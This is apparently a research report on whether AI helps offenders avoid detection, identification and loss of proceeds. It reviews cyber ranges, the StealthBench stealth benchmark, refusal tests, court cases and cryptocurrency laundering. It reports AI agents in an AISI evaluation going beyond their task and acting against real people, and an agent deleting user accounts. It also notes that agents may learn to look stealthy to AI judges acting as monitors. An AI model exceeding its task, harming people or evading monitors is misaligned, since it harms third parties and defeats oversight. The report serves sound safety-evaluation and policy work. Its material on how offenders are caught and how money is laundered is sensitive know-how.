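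AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months on the range and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could get them to do.

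Zero Energy is hardened (difficult to break into) but barely monitored. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the range ran automated endpoint protection, software on each computer that looks for malicious activity. It had no security operations centre, the team that reads alerts in a large organisation, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. It also had no ordinary users, whose activity might hide an intruder or whose complaints might expose one. A network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

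Compared with the older ranges, AISI added a machine that might detect the intruder but nobody to act on what it detected. Zorz gives a median working time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A real security team would have had that long to spot them.

This also means that a faster model can be more likely to go unnoticed without being any better at hiding. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour (an invented figure). A run of 42.6 hours would go unnoticed about 11% of the time, and a run of 15.4 hours about 45% of the time, making the newer model four times as likely to finish undisturbed. Some of that advantage would disappear if it worked faster by making more noise in each hour. A test without responders can't measure either effect.

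According to Constantin, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. That is reasonable, because OpenAI's definition of Critical is about breaking into well-protected systems. But some of the best public evidence for this rating, the highest any OpenAI model has received, comes from a network where the models never had to hide from a person. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy gives no figure for uplift of either kind.

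### Habits when nobody mentions hiding

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) aims to measure how discreetly an AI agent works while it attacks. Dawson and Wood, both security researchers, had used agents to look for flaws in companies' systems through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The agents found real ones but kept making mistakes that an experienced human would avoid, such as leaking a password they had just discovered into the target's own records. Dawson and Wood built 14 small web applications based on 11 such incidents. In each, an agent can demonstrate the flaw either quietly or recklessly.

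The study ran eight models, with a target of five attempts at every scenario, or 560 runs. Repeats to make up for technical failures brought the total to 771. A run counted as a *safe success* if the agent found the flag and at least two of three AI judges, reading the full record of its actions, found no lapse in stealth. The agents found the flag in 68% of runs, but only 44% of runs were safe successes. In about 24% of runs, the agent found the flag but failed on stealth.

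Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scored highest at 53.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Trinity Large Thinking tied for last at 34.8%.

The 54% figure counts all runs, including those in which the agent never found the flag, so it is not the chance of getting away with the attack. Opus 4.8 found the flag in 95 of 117 runs, and 63 of those successes were clean, or about two thirds. Trinity, one of the two lowest-ranked models, found it in only 47 of 115 runs, but 40 of those successes were clean. That is 85%, the highest share of any model. Dawson and Wood's explanation is that some models avoid reckless actions partly by avoiding difficult ones.

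A model's overall percentage also depends on which scenarios it repeated most. Opus 4.8 has ten runs on each of the seven scenarios where it achieved at least one safe success, and between five and nine on each of the others. If all 14 scenarios count equally, its score falls from 54% to 45%. In one scenario every run of every model was a safe success, and in four others no run was. With so few scenarios, adding or removing a couple could change the results substantially.

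The judges are another weak point. All three agreed in 88% of cases, which shows that the written criteria were clear enough to apply consistently. But Dawson and Wood acknowledge that agreement is not evidence of accuracy. They also tested all three judge models as agents, and no human experts checked the verdicts. The scenarios also included no one whose job was to notice the agent. "Stealthy" therefore means that at least two AI judges saw nothing careless in the record, which may not match what a company's security team would have seen.

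Some criteria concern damage as much as hiding. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol changed all five users' accounts and then deleted them. That would attract attention, but it would also be unacceptable in a paid security test even if nobody noticed. Other criteria penalise agents for experimenting on real users' accounts. A company hiring an AI tester would care about this, while a criminal would care only if it raised the risk of getting caught.

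A few criteria bear on attribution, such as leaving identifying information in the target's records. In one scenario the agents found the flag in 70% of runs, but the judges failed all of those runs because the agents had relied on infrastructure that was lasting or could identify its operator. This is the closest any of these tests comes to the clues a detective would use, but StealthBench still falls well short of measuring whether a detective could follow such a clue to a person.

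The most important limit on StealthBench's relevance to crime is that its prompt told the agents to investigate the target and retrieve the flag, but not to stay hidden. Dawson and Wood left this out on purpose to see the models' normal behaviour. The scores therefore measure how stealthy agents are by default, whereas an offender who wanted to hide would ask for stealth. Dawson and Wood report that agents in the original incidents made such mistakes even when explicitly told not to, which suggests that asking might not help much, but StealthBench includes no runs in which agents were told to stay hidden.

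Adding them would be cheap, since the whole evaluation cost $345, or less than 45 cents per run including judging. However, the instruction might make some models refuse. Claude Opus 5 refused even the neutral version, and Dawson and Wood left the model out of the results.

Dawson and Wood suspect that the carelessness comes from training, which rewards models for completing a task and rarely penalises the traces they leave behind. If so, a developer or anyone with an open-weight model may be able to train it away easily. But they present this as a hypothesis, and their set-up may have contributed. It cut off any command after 30 seconds, while some of the applications' limits on repeated requests took 60 seconds to reset, which may have pushed agents towards workarounds.

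### Willingness to help

Refusal benchmarks measure whether a model will help at all. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes one with 1,849 cyber misuse prompts by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The leading open-weight model gave rule-breaking answers to 44% of the prompts. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model and below 1% for two of them. These figures cover cyber misuse as a whole, so a model with a good score could still do badly on questions about covering tracks.

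Other refusal tests do include such requests. Linder and colleagues' request to clear activity logs and Lukošiūtė and Swanda's example of wiping a disk are both anti-forensics on a computer system.

It is not clear how many fraud and refusal benchmarks contain questions about laundering money or avoiding the police. Even a benchmark of only such questions would measure evasion uplift only roughly, because a model may give wrong advice or refuse questions whose answers offenders don't need.

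Oathout and colleagues partly check whether the help is any good. They score the user's request separately from the model's response, and recommend having experts judge whether what an AI agent built is actually dangerous. Someone testing a model's help with fraud could similarly ask a bank's investigators whether a laundering plan would have fooled them. The tester could start with the Monetization tactic in MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, although it covers only what a bank can see.

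### Which outcomes the tests reach

Set against the three outcomes that people call evasion, the cyber tests compare as follows.

| Test | What earns a good score | Staying unnoticed | Staying unidentified | Avoiding conviction or keeping the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues, 50 challenges | Finding the flag within 30 commands | Yes, against security software | Part of one group's description, with no score of its own | No |
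| Irregular, evasion challenges | Average success over repeated attempts | Yes, against security and monitoring tools | No | No |
| AISI, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Number of steps completed | No | No | No |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Control of the research part of the network | Only against automated protection | No | No |
| Dawson and Wood, StealthBench | Finding the flag without a lapse that the AI judges object to | In the judges' opinion | A few criteria about identifying traces | No |

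The last column is empty because these tests, like the attack chain, end when the attacker reaches the target. In one experiment outside the table, AI agents imitated known hacking groups. It is relevant to whether analysts would blame the right group, but not to whether police could find the person behind an attack.

What the tests call evasion also belongs largely to attack uplift. If an alarm goes off halfway through a break-in, the defenders can throw the intruder out, so a model that avoids alarms raises *p*, the chance that the attack succeeds. It may do little for *q*, the chance that an offender who has already succeeded gets away with it. (Spying is an exception, because an operation that nobody discovers gives investigators nothing to investigate.)

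Flynn and colleagues' complaint is somewhat weaker than it was in 2025. A company can now buy a test of how well its model evades security software, and at least one company does. But the deterrence argument depends on *q*, and a model that scored 100% on Irregular's evasion challenges might still be useless to someone the police were looking for.

### Proposals for better tests

Most published proposals would make detection tests more realistic. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy provides part of this but still lacks incident response. Human responders would be expensive, since a dozen runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed would take more than 180 hours. AI responders would cost less, but the result would then depend on how good they were.

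AISI has also found a simple way to get realistic alarms. It had AI agents look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, which had exactly the same detection systems and defences as the original. Other organisations that already keep such a copy could record which of an agent's actions their existing tools flagged, without building a range from scratch.

Dawson and Wood want to compare their AI judges with human experts and commercial endpoint protection, to see whether the judges flag the same actions that real defenders and products notice. They also want to score individual actions as well as whole runs, and to test arrangements in which one agent delegates work to others. Delegation could matter a lot, because a careless helper might expose a careful agent that never sees the helper's actions.

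Rodriguez and colleagues proposed scoring a model by how much cheaper it makes an attack. For each expensive stage, testers would measure how long the AI takes compared with a person or existing tools, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the job against many targets. They would then combine these results into a score for the whole attack. The method would suit laundering and anonymity well because both have prices. A tester could find out what a criminal pays for a service now and estimate how much of that the model would save.

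None of these proposals includes someone trying to identify the offender. A human uplift study with professional investigators would measure *q* directly, which nothing in the table does. However, the volunteers playing the offenders would have much less to lose than real offenders.

### The risks of running and publishing them

A test of how well agents hide also shows what gives them away. Dawson and Wood nevertheless released all of StealthBench, including the scenarios, the full records of the runs and the judges' verdicts. They argue that every lapse they measure is an opportunity for detection, so a judge that recognises lapses could also work as a monitor that catches agents in the act. This is a good argument where defenders have been slow to learn what agents do wrong, but its weak point is that the same material can teach agents to avoid those mistakes. A score for discretion can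 serve as a reward in training, and Dawson and Wood list detailed feedback for training among the uses of a future version. They also warn that agents could learn to look stealthy to the judges while still making the same mistakes.

Even a public ranking of models by stealth carries some risk, because an offender could use it to choose a model, although today's scores are low. GLM 5.2, which came third, is an open-weight model, so an offender can run it without leaving any record with a provider. AISI found that it trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability.

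The companies that test models commercially publish less. Irregular gives scores and general descriptions, but withholds technical details of the flaws its tests uncover because some may still be present in systems people use. Google used private challenges so that models could not have seen the answers in training. As a result, outsiders cannot find out what evading attribution involved in the challenges behind Google's 40%, or how many of the solved challenges were about it.

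For tests of evading detection, a sensible compromise would be to publish the design, the categories and a score for each category, and to share the tasks only with people who have a reason to check them. The case for secrecy is stronger for tests of anonymity and laundering, because police forces and banks in dozens of countries can't change their methods nearly as fast as a company can change its security software after a weakness becomes public.

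Running the tests can also do harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access and monitoring while tests run. A realistic test of hiding an identity or moving money would carry a greater risk of such harm, because the accounts, payment services and other people's records it involves are mostly on the open internet. Testers would first have to build convincing imitations of them.

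## How cyber and fraud offenders have been identified

None of the published tests includes an investigator, so past cases in which investigators caught the offender are the best guide to what an investigator would look for. These cases may also show how often offenders were caught because of mistakes that better advice could have prevented.

Researchers have collected hundreds of cases of online crime, mostly to find out who the offenders are or how they organise themselves. Only one of the collections discussed here records what first led police to each defendant.

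### The leads in 136 American cases

In *Onion Services in the Wild* (2024), Tippe and Tippe studied people who used or ran hidden services, which are websites that can be reached only through Tor. Tor is a network that passes each connection through several volunteers' computers so that neither the site nor the visitor learns where the other is. In September 2023 they searched the U.S. Department of Justice's website for press releases that mentioned the darknet, hidden services or the Tor network, then looked up the court files. They found 184 cases and dropped 48 because the documents disclosed too little about the investigation, which left 136 cases from 2011 to 2023.

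For each case, they recorded which of 17 investigative methods police had used and which had produced the *identifying lead*, the breakthrough that tied the crime to a person. Where the documents were vague, they inferred the method if only one explanation was plausible. Three reviewers coded ten of the cases separately and mostly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

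The table below converts their paper's percentages for each method and type of offence into numbers of leads, and groups the methods into broader kinds. The right-hand column leaves out drug sellers and people who shared child abuse material, who make up most of the sample, along with a few other buyers and sellers and one spy.

| What supplied the lead | All 136 cases | 26 cases against hackers and people who ran or worked for hidden sites |
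|---|---|---|
| Watching people's movements, or searching places and objects | 33 | 0 |
| Sites and servers | 30 | 10 |
| Arrested partners, undercover agents and other witnesses | 24 | 2 |
| Links between online and real identities | 23 | 6 |
| Linked accounts and online monitoring | 7 | 3 |
| Cryptocurrency tracing | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 123 | 23 |

A case with several defendants can have several leads, so at least 13 of the 136 cases have no known lead.

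The overall figures are a poor guide to hacking. Drug sellers, who have to send parcels, account for 26 of the 33 leads in the top row. The right-hand column has no physical leads, but it covers only 26 cases, and only three of those are about hacking. Those three cases had four leads in total: a linked pseudonym, a linked account, a characteristic that two identities shared, and a cryptocurrency trace.

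Tippe and Tippe conclude that investigators relied mainly on users' mistakes, and that most defendants could have escaped if they had behaved differently. This supports the case for evasion tests, since a chatbot could plausibly warn its user about such mistakes. But their conclusion relies on hindsight, and 46 of the 123 leads depended on what someone else did. In 24, a partner, agent or witness provided the information. In 19, police had planted software on a site the defendant used, and in three, university researchers had broken through the Tor network's own protection.

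Police also seldom relied on one kind of evidence. The percentages add up to an average of almost six of the 17 methods per case. An offender who avoided one mistake would often have left plenty of other evidence, although investigators might never have had a reason to look at that person. Many methods only confirmed a suspicion. Undercover work, for example, featured in 90 cases but supplied the lead in six.

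Once police had a suspect, the case usually ended in a conviction. Defendants pleaded guilty in 78% of cases, and none of the trials ended in an acquittal. Defendants disputed the technical evidence in 12% of cases, and no court threw it out. Of the three outcomes called evasion, staying unidentified therefore mattered most to these defendants. The sample exaggerates this because prosecutors tend to publicise cases they expect to win.

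### Larger and richer collections

The *Digest of Cyber Organized Crime* (2021), from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), covers more than 100 cases that ended between 2000 and 2020, from more than 20 jurisdictions. UNODC started with its own case-law database, asked national experts for more cases, and required court documents for each one. It chose cases to represent many regions and types of crime, so the digest can't show how common any method is. The digest is more useful for its accounts of individual investigations.

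Alice Hutchings's *Cambridge Computer Crime Database* lists people arrested, charged or prosecuted in the UK since 2010. *Inside out*, by Hutchings and Collier, analyses its 736 entries for 2010 to 2018, which came from news reports and police press releases. Of the 702 entries left after removing acquittals and dropped charges, a quarter were still unresolved and 67% involved at least one alleged co-offender. Each entry has its own age and gender, so the database seems to count a gang of ten as ten entries and a lone hacker as one, which would make the 67% higher than if each case were counted once.

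*The Computer Misuse Act and Hackers* (Crawford, 2021), a master's project at Royal Holloway, reviewed 132 people convicted under Britain's main hacking law since 2008. Crawford relied mostly on press reports but took some cases from the Cambridge database, so his sample overlaps with it. He decided that 32 people were not hackers because they had not got past any security control. Most of them were law enforcement officials who had misused police systems. He rated 64 of the other 100 as unskilled or low-skilled, 28 as semi-skilled and eight as highly skilled, including members of the well-known hacking group LulzSec.

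Neither British study recorded how police identified the offenders. *Cybercriminal networks in the UK and Beyond* (Lusthaus, Kleemans and colleagues, 2023) gives the closest look at British investigations. The researchers interviewed investigators from ten closed cases of cybercrime for profit and read non-public police and prosecution files. The police suggested five cases, the lead researcher suggested four, and both suggested the tenth. The selection favours serious and international crime. The researchers' checklist included how each investigation began, but the article reports this for only a few.

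### Links between online and real identities

Offenders may use an invented name for years, and it can become linked to a real person's details, such as an email address. In *United States v. Babadjov*, a 2016 case in California, a public encryption key was registered to an email address. Investigators searched social media for the address and found a Facebook account.

Tippe and Tippe count this as three methods: using public information, reading the data attached to it, and linking pseudonyms. Their categories therefore overlap, which explains why no single type of link supplied many leads even though links supplied 23 in total. Some types helped only after police had a suspect. Encryption keys, for example, featured in 19% of cases but never supplied the lead.

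Advice could probably make the most difference to this kind of trace, since the offender creates the link. However, advice cannot help an offender take back information that others already hold, and someone who starts asking an AI for help in 2026 may have ten years of old accounts.

### Seized servers and forums

Police who take over a criminal website may be able to identify many of its users at once. In 2017 Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, a dark-web market, and kept it running. The authorities then shut down AlphaBay, a larger market, and many of its users moved to Hansa, where the police were collecting information about them. UNODC describes this as a joint operation with the FBI, the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and other European forces. Police announced the seizure of Hansa only after they had the information they wanted. American courts also sentenced some of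 AlphaBay's staff. One moderator, who had settled disputes between buyers and sellers, received 11 years.

Police can also set up the service themselves. In Operation Trojan Shield, which became public in 2021, they supplied criminals with phones that had a hidden feature for sending encrypted messages through a system the police ran.

In the American sample, 18 of the 30 leads from sites and servers came from two operations against sites that shared child abuse material, Playpen and Torpedo. After seizing Playpen, the FBI kept the site running and used software to identify visitors' computers. The three cases that resulted from breaking Tor's protection all stem from one research project in 2014, which also exposed more than 400 hidden services. The FBI obtained the results from the institute that did the research. The 136 cases are therefore far from independent, and the totals would have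 been quite different if investigators had chosen a few targets differently.

Police seem to be selective about when they use their own software or attacks on Tor to identify offenders. Neither technique identified any of the 63 drug sellers in the sample. Tippe and Tippe think that police reserve these techniques for other offences, partly because publicity soon makes them useless. A thief or fraudster's risk of being traced this way may therefore depend on how seriously the police take the forum they use, as well as on how careful the offender is.

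### Informants, undercover agents and arrested partners

Police can join criminal forums undercover because the forums have to admit strangers. An FBI agent posing as a criminal joined DarkMarket, a closed forum for cybercriminals, and eventually became one of its administrators. The FBI announced in October 2008 that it had taken the forum down.

Arrested partners were a more productive source than undercover agents in the American cases. Information from a co-conspirator featured in only 29 of them but supplied the lead in 14. Ten of those 14 cases were against drug sellers, so the figures may not apply to hackers. Still, if most people in the Cambridge database had accomplices, those accomplices could have given evidence against them.

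An offender's cooperation does not always help police identify the rest of a group. In *R v. Mara*, an Australian case in UNODC's digest, police spent 26 months inside a group of 43 people who traded child abuse material. A core member pleaded guilty and cooperated, but investigators still could not identify the others.

Even with better advice, an offender has little control over what a partner tells the police. AI could help an offender more by doing work that would otherwise require a partner, since the police would then have one fewer person to question.

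### Records held by companies

Most online crime depends on services from ordinary companies, which keep records of who pays them. Freedom Hosting hosted hidden websites, including many that shared child abuse material. The FBI located its server and asked France for legal assistance, which produced evidence that the account belonged to Eric Eoin Marques. Tippe and Tippe add that investigators followed accounts connected to the payment details to an address in Dublin, where Irish police confirmed that he lived. Marques later signed a plea agreement in an American court.

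Investigators searched linked accounts, such as email and hosting accounts, in 53% of the American cases and in all 16 cases against people who ran hidden sites. These searches seldom supplied the first lead, but they often helped investigators use an existing clue to identify a suspect. Offenders cannot delete a company's copy of their account data the way Lichtenstein deleted the logs on Bitfinex's network.

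Investigators depend on what the company kept. UNODC notes that a company may never have stored the data, or may have deleted or overwritten it before anyone asked. The records may also be in another country, where investigators need a formal request or good contacts. International cooperation was part of 94% of the American cases against hidden-site operators.

An employer's records can also identify an offender. Crawford found that 53 of the 132 people he reviewed were insiders, mostly current or former employees. He thinks evidence against insiders is often easier to get because workplaces monitor access to their systems. Advice on anonymity would presumably help someone less if their employer has a short list of people with access to the stolen data.

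Money can also lead to a name, though cryptocurrency tracing supplied only six leads in the American sample.

### The people around a fraud

Fraudsters have to communicate with their victims, which gives investigators another way to investigate them. In an American case from UNODC's digest, a woman reported that she was the target of an international romance fraud. An agent from Homeland Security Investigations posed as her and continued the correspondence. The messages helped the authorities work out how large the fraud was and eventually bring the perpetrators to justice.

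In this case the victim's report started the investigation, and her continuing relationship with the fraudsters became a source of evidence. An AI that writes more convincing messages might delay such a report by keeping a victim from realising what is happening for longer. Most misuse tests would classify this as persuasion, although it also affects the chance of getting caught.

The proceeds of a fraud usually have to arrive somewhere near the victim. Lusthaus and colleagues found that many of the networks they studied had one team that deceived people or infected their computers and another that received the money through *money mules*, people who accept stolen money into their bank accounts and pass it on. The receiving teams were much the same whether they worked for Russian-speaking malware writers, Romanian sellers of non-existent cars or Nigerian email fraudsters.

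The mule teams were often in Britain, where police could watch and arrest them by traditional methods. Police caught the teams' senior organisers as well as ordinary mules. In one of the ten cases, a Romanian gang stole more than £1 million from over 50 cash machines, but had to open each machine in person to install the malicious software.

Six or seven of the ten networks had important offline connections (the article's text and summary table give different counts). Members often shared a language or home region, which may have helped them trust one another. Lusthaus and colleagues point out that these connections can also produce leads for the police. They make it harder to apply the results of cyber tests to fraud, because a model could be excellent at keeping a user anonymous online but little help to a mule whose neighbours know where he lives.

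Distrust among offenders has also produced evidence. Members of a network that tricked companies into paying false invoices kept detailed screenshots of their frauds and of the money they moved, probably to prove to their partners that they had done their share. The screenshots later provided much of the evidence in the case. A chatbot could have told them that the screenshots were incriminating, but they may well have known that already, and they still needed a way to work with people they didn't trust.

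The people who organised the attacks from abroad were much harder to reach, even when police knew a lot about them. British officers travelled to the former Soviet Union to investigate a group that had used malware to steal more than £2 million from bank accounts. Several of its members reportedly had connections to senior politicians. At least once, local officers took money from a member of the group and made no arrests. Romanian police warned their British colleagues that the gang behind the non-existent cars might have infiltrated the Romanian force. Someone with that kind of protection would gain little from further help with staying anonymous.

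In one intermediate case, a British man spread ransomware through advertisements on pornography sites for a Russian-speaking group that he dealt with only online. He did the same kind of business as his partners abroad, but he had more to gain than they did from staying unidentified because he lived where British police could arrest him.

### Who is missing from the record

All of these sources describe people whom the authorities caught or at least charged, so they miss offenders whose cases stopped earlier. UNODC lists the stages a case must pass through: someone reports the crime, the police investigate, prosecutors bring charges, the case reaches court, and the court publishes its decision. Cases with a cooperative victim, a local suspect and clear evidence are more likely to pass each stage.

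Differences in reporting can distort data on who commits workplace crime. Police officers and police staff are the largest group of workplace offenders in the Cambridge database. Hutchings and Collier think this likely reflects which organisations pursue criminal cases against their own people. They cite a Swiss survey by Isenring and colleagues in which only 9.5% of the financial sector reported crimes by employees to the police.

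Crawford expects unskilled hackers to be over-represented among people with convictions, because they are more likely to make mistakes that identify them. His own sample is skewed the other way, because newspapers prefer stories about talented hackers. Even so, he estimates that the Act had produced not many more than eight convictions of highly skilled hackers in 12 years, although courts may have convicted others under different laws. He also cites research by Voiskounsky and colleagues in which Russian hackers dismissed anyone convicted of cybercrime as a "lamer", not a real hacker.

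This makes evasion uplift hard to estimate from court files. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 careless offenders and 1,000 careful ones, and police catch 100 of the careless and 10 of the careful. About 91% of the people in the files would be careless, even though only half of all offenders are. If AI made the careless offenders as hard to catch as the careful ones, the number caught would fall from 110 to 20.

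But the careful offenders may escape for another reason. If most of them live in countries that won't extradite them, giving their advice to careless people in London or Chicago would change much less. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know about the 1,890 offenders whom nobody caught.

A better comparison would be between offenders the police identified and offenders they didn't, for similar crimes committed from the same country. None of these studies makes that comparison. The ten British investigations come closest, because the files describe some suspects who escaped prosecution. In one, up to ten hackers attacked a large company. Police suspected a foreign state at first, took years to resolve the case, and did not prosecute everyone involved.

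### What court files leave out

The documents may also omit how the police found someone. Tippe and Tippe excluded 48 cases for lack of detail, and took the gaps as a sign that police wanted to keep some methods secret. Police may be most secretive about the worst crimes. Four of the 12 abuse cases they excluded involved people who had produced child abuse material, compared with only two of the 33 they kept.

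Some accounts leave out how investigators got their first lead. The American filings on Playpen start with a foreign police agency telling the FBI that it suspected an internet address belonged to the site. The FBI confirmed this. Tippe and Tippe attribute the lead to a mistake in the site's setup, which is a reasonable inference, but the filing they quote doesn't explain how the foreign agency came to suspect the address.

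Defence lawyers sometimes suspect *parallel construction*, in which investigators find a suspect by one method and then present a different route to the same evidence in court. Lawyers alleged this in the case of Silk Road, an early dark-web market, and the court never fully resolved the allegation. Tippe and Tippe found no serious reason to doubt the technical evidence in the documents they read. But their high agreement score doesn't rule out parallel construction, because reviewers can agree perfectly about what a misleading document says.

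Prosecutors have given up a case to protect an investigative method. In *United States v. Michaud*, which arose from the Playpen investigation, the government refused to let the defence examine the FBI's software, even confidentially. The judge excluded the evidence the software had produced, and the government asked the court to dismiss the charges.

The public may learn little about how investigators identified a suspect, as in the case of LockBit, a group that extorted money by locking up victims' computers. In May 2024 the United States charged a Russian man, Dmitry Khoroshev, with leading the group. The person who ran LockBit under a pseudonym replied that the authorities had the wrong man and had not explained how they made the connection. Krebs on Security (2024), a news site about cybercrime, traced email addresses and other details from Khoroshev's registered businesses to nicknames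 used on hacking forums between 2011 and 2016. But it found no obvious link between those nicknames and the one in the indictment, a name that first appeared in 2019, and it said its timeline did not prove he was LockBit's leader.

The authorities probably know more than they have disclosed. The FBI had seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, apparently after a long infiltration, and the United States had already charged or sanctioned at least five other alleged members. Krebs on Security suggests that evidence from those investigations may have helped, and that the government could also have traced payments. The public evidence doesn't show whether investigators identified him through an old mistake, a seized server, a talkative partner or a payment.

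If agencies hide the methods they most want to use again, published counts will overstate how often offenders are caught through their own mistakes, which police can reveal without hurting future investigations. AI advice on avoiding mistakes would then reduce the risk of capture by less than those counts suggest.

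## How stolen money is traced, and where AI enters laundering

Cryptocurrency tracing supplied only six of the 123 first leads in the American dark-web cases. But a thief who leaves no other clue has to turn the stolen money into something usable, and doing so can expose them years after the crime. Tests of AI misuse don't cover laundering, so evidence on what AI adds to it has to come from finance ministries, international bodies and companies that sell tracing services.

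### Where money meets a name

Someone can hold stolen cryptocurrency without giving their name, but most sellers of houses, cars and groceries want ordinary money. The US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* says that offenders often have to convert their cryptocurrency for this reason. To do so, they have to deal with a company that checks its customers' identity or a person who will handle the money for them. Large cash purchases can also attract attention, since American businesses must report cash payments of more than $10,000.

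American banks report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. From 2020 to 2024, financial institutions filed over 137,000 reports, covering $312 billion, about suspected Chinese money laundering networks. The Treasury considers these networks the dominant professional launderers for drug traffickers and other international criminals. The $312 billion is the total of suspicious transactions, not proven laundering. A report doesn't stop a payment by itself, but it gives investigators a record to search if they later look into the account holder.

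Most cryptocurrencies record transfers on a public ledger, a permanent list that anyone can read. Investigators can use it to follow coins from one wallet to the next, but wallets are listed by address, without their owners' names. In Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, says of its own work that the ledger shows where assets went but doesn't directly identify who controls each wallet. To find that out, investigators need a company somewhere along the trail that knows its customer.

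Companies that check customers' identities don't always stop dirty money. In 2023 Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, admitted breaking American anti-laundering laws and had to accept two court-appointed monitors. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found that more than $408 million flowed from Huione, a Cambodian financial group, into Binance customers' accounts between July 2024 and July 2025. The payments continued after American authorities named Huione a "primary money laundering concern". Some of the money may have been legitimate, but the monitors evidently did not stop the payments.

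Money mules put a person between the offender and the bank. The Treasury distinguishes mules who don't know they are helping criminals, mules who ignore obvious warning signs, and mules who knowingly take part. Unwitting mules tend to use their own names and accounts, which makes them easy to find, but they may know little about whoever recruited them. Knowing mules more often use false identities and companies that exist only on paper. They can also be expensive. One Maryland man usually kept 20% or more of the money he moved for romance and investment fraudsters, and received a 42-month sentence.

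Companies can sometimes freeze stolen money before thieves move it out of reach. This is easiest with some *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar, because their issuers can block an address from using the coins. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. The Treasury says that blocking stablecoin addresses has helped police seize hundreds of millions of dollars.

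### A recovery and an escape

Agents investigating the Bitfinex theft recovered more than three quarters of the stolen coins without any freeze, because they found the keys. After the theft from Binance on October 29, 2026, by contrast, cryptocurrency companies froze $2.7 billion of the $6.3 billion stolen. The Justice Department obtained court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, according to department figures in Greig (2026), *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*. A senior official said the department had helped to halt "about half" of the theft, but 43% of the stolen money was frozen and about 19% was under court control.

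Whether stolen money was frozen depended mostly on speed and the type of coin. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) estimates that stablecoin issuers froze about $2.4 billion, which would be nearly all of the frozen money. The rest of the stolen money, about $3.6 billion, was not frozen.

By November 2, however, the thieves had probably turned very little of the stolen money into cash. Elliptic had followed it through about 12,000 wallets and found $3.24 billion still in addresses connected with the attack, mainly in bitcoin and ether. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) cites researchers who said the thieves were getting closer to cashing out by late November. They were using services that included an exchange the FBI had urged not to help them.

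Within hours, someone suggested that the thief might be North Korea, and White answered "very likely", because the country is behind almost every cryptocurrency theft of this size. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service named the North Korean group TraderTraitor that weekend, and that the FBI published a list of the group's addresses. Naming the group did little to raise its members' risk of prison, but it gave exchanges a reason to refuse the coins. For these thieves, evasion means keeping the money, and it hardly matters whether the group is identified.

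They also need other people to launder the money. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has tracked North Korean hackers for years, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. DL News, which covers cryptocurrency, reports that a partner in Hong Kong helped convert over $100 million linked to the 2025 theft from Bybit, another exchange, or about 7% of the $1.4 billion stolen there. In NK Pro's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026), the British think tank RUSI warns that investigators now have to follow such money beyond the ledger, into organised crime networks and cash.

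Some widely repeated totals come from companies with a commercial interest in them. For example, TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* links well over half of the $2.7 billion stolen in cryptocurrency hacks in 2025 to North Korea. That share depends on the company's judgement about who carried out each theft, and a large share helps advertise its tracing tools. The official figures for Binance measure what companies froze more reliably than what the thieves will eventually keep.

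### What public bodies have seen AI do

*Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) gives the fullest official account of how AI is used in laundering. It was published by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings that AI generates to imitate real people. The paper mostly describes actual events in its first half and possible ones in its second.

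In one country, criminals combined stolen identity documents with suspects' own details to create "hybrid" identities, which they used to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. In another case, fraudsters made a fake news broadcast in which well-known presenters promoted shares in a fraudulent company. Authorities traced the proceeds into a central account and on to cryptocurrency wallets, but the offenders had used deepfakes to pass the wallet provider's identity checks. This made it harder to find out who ultimately owned the wallets.

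That second case comes close to showing that AI helped criminals evade investigation after a successful crime, because the false identities obstructed investigators who could already trace the money. But the wallet provider was under foreign sanctions, and it is hard to say how much difference AI made, since a more careful company might have rejected the deepfakes and a less careful one might have accepted an ordinary forgery.

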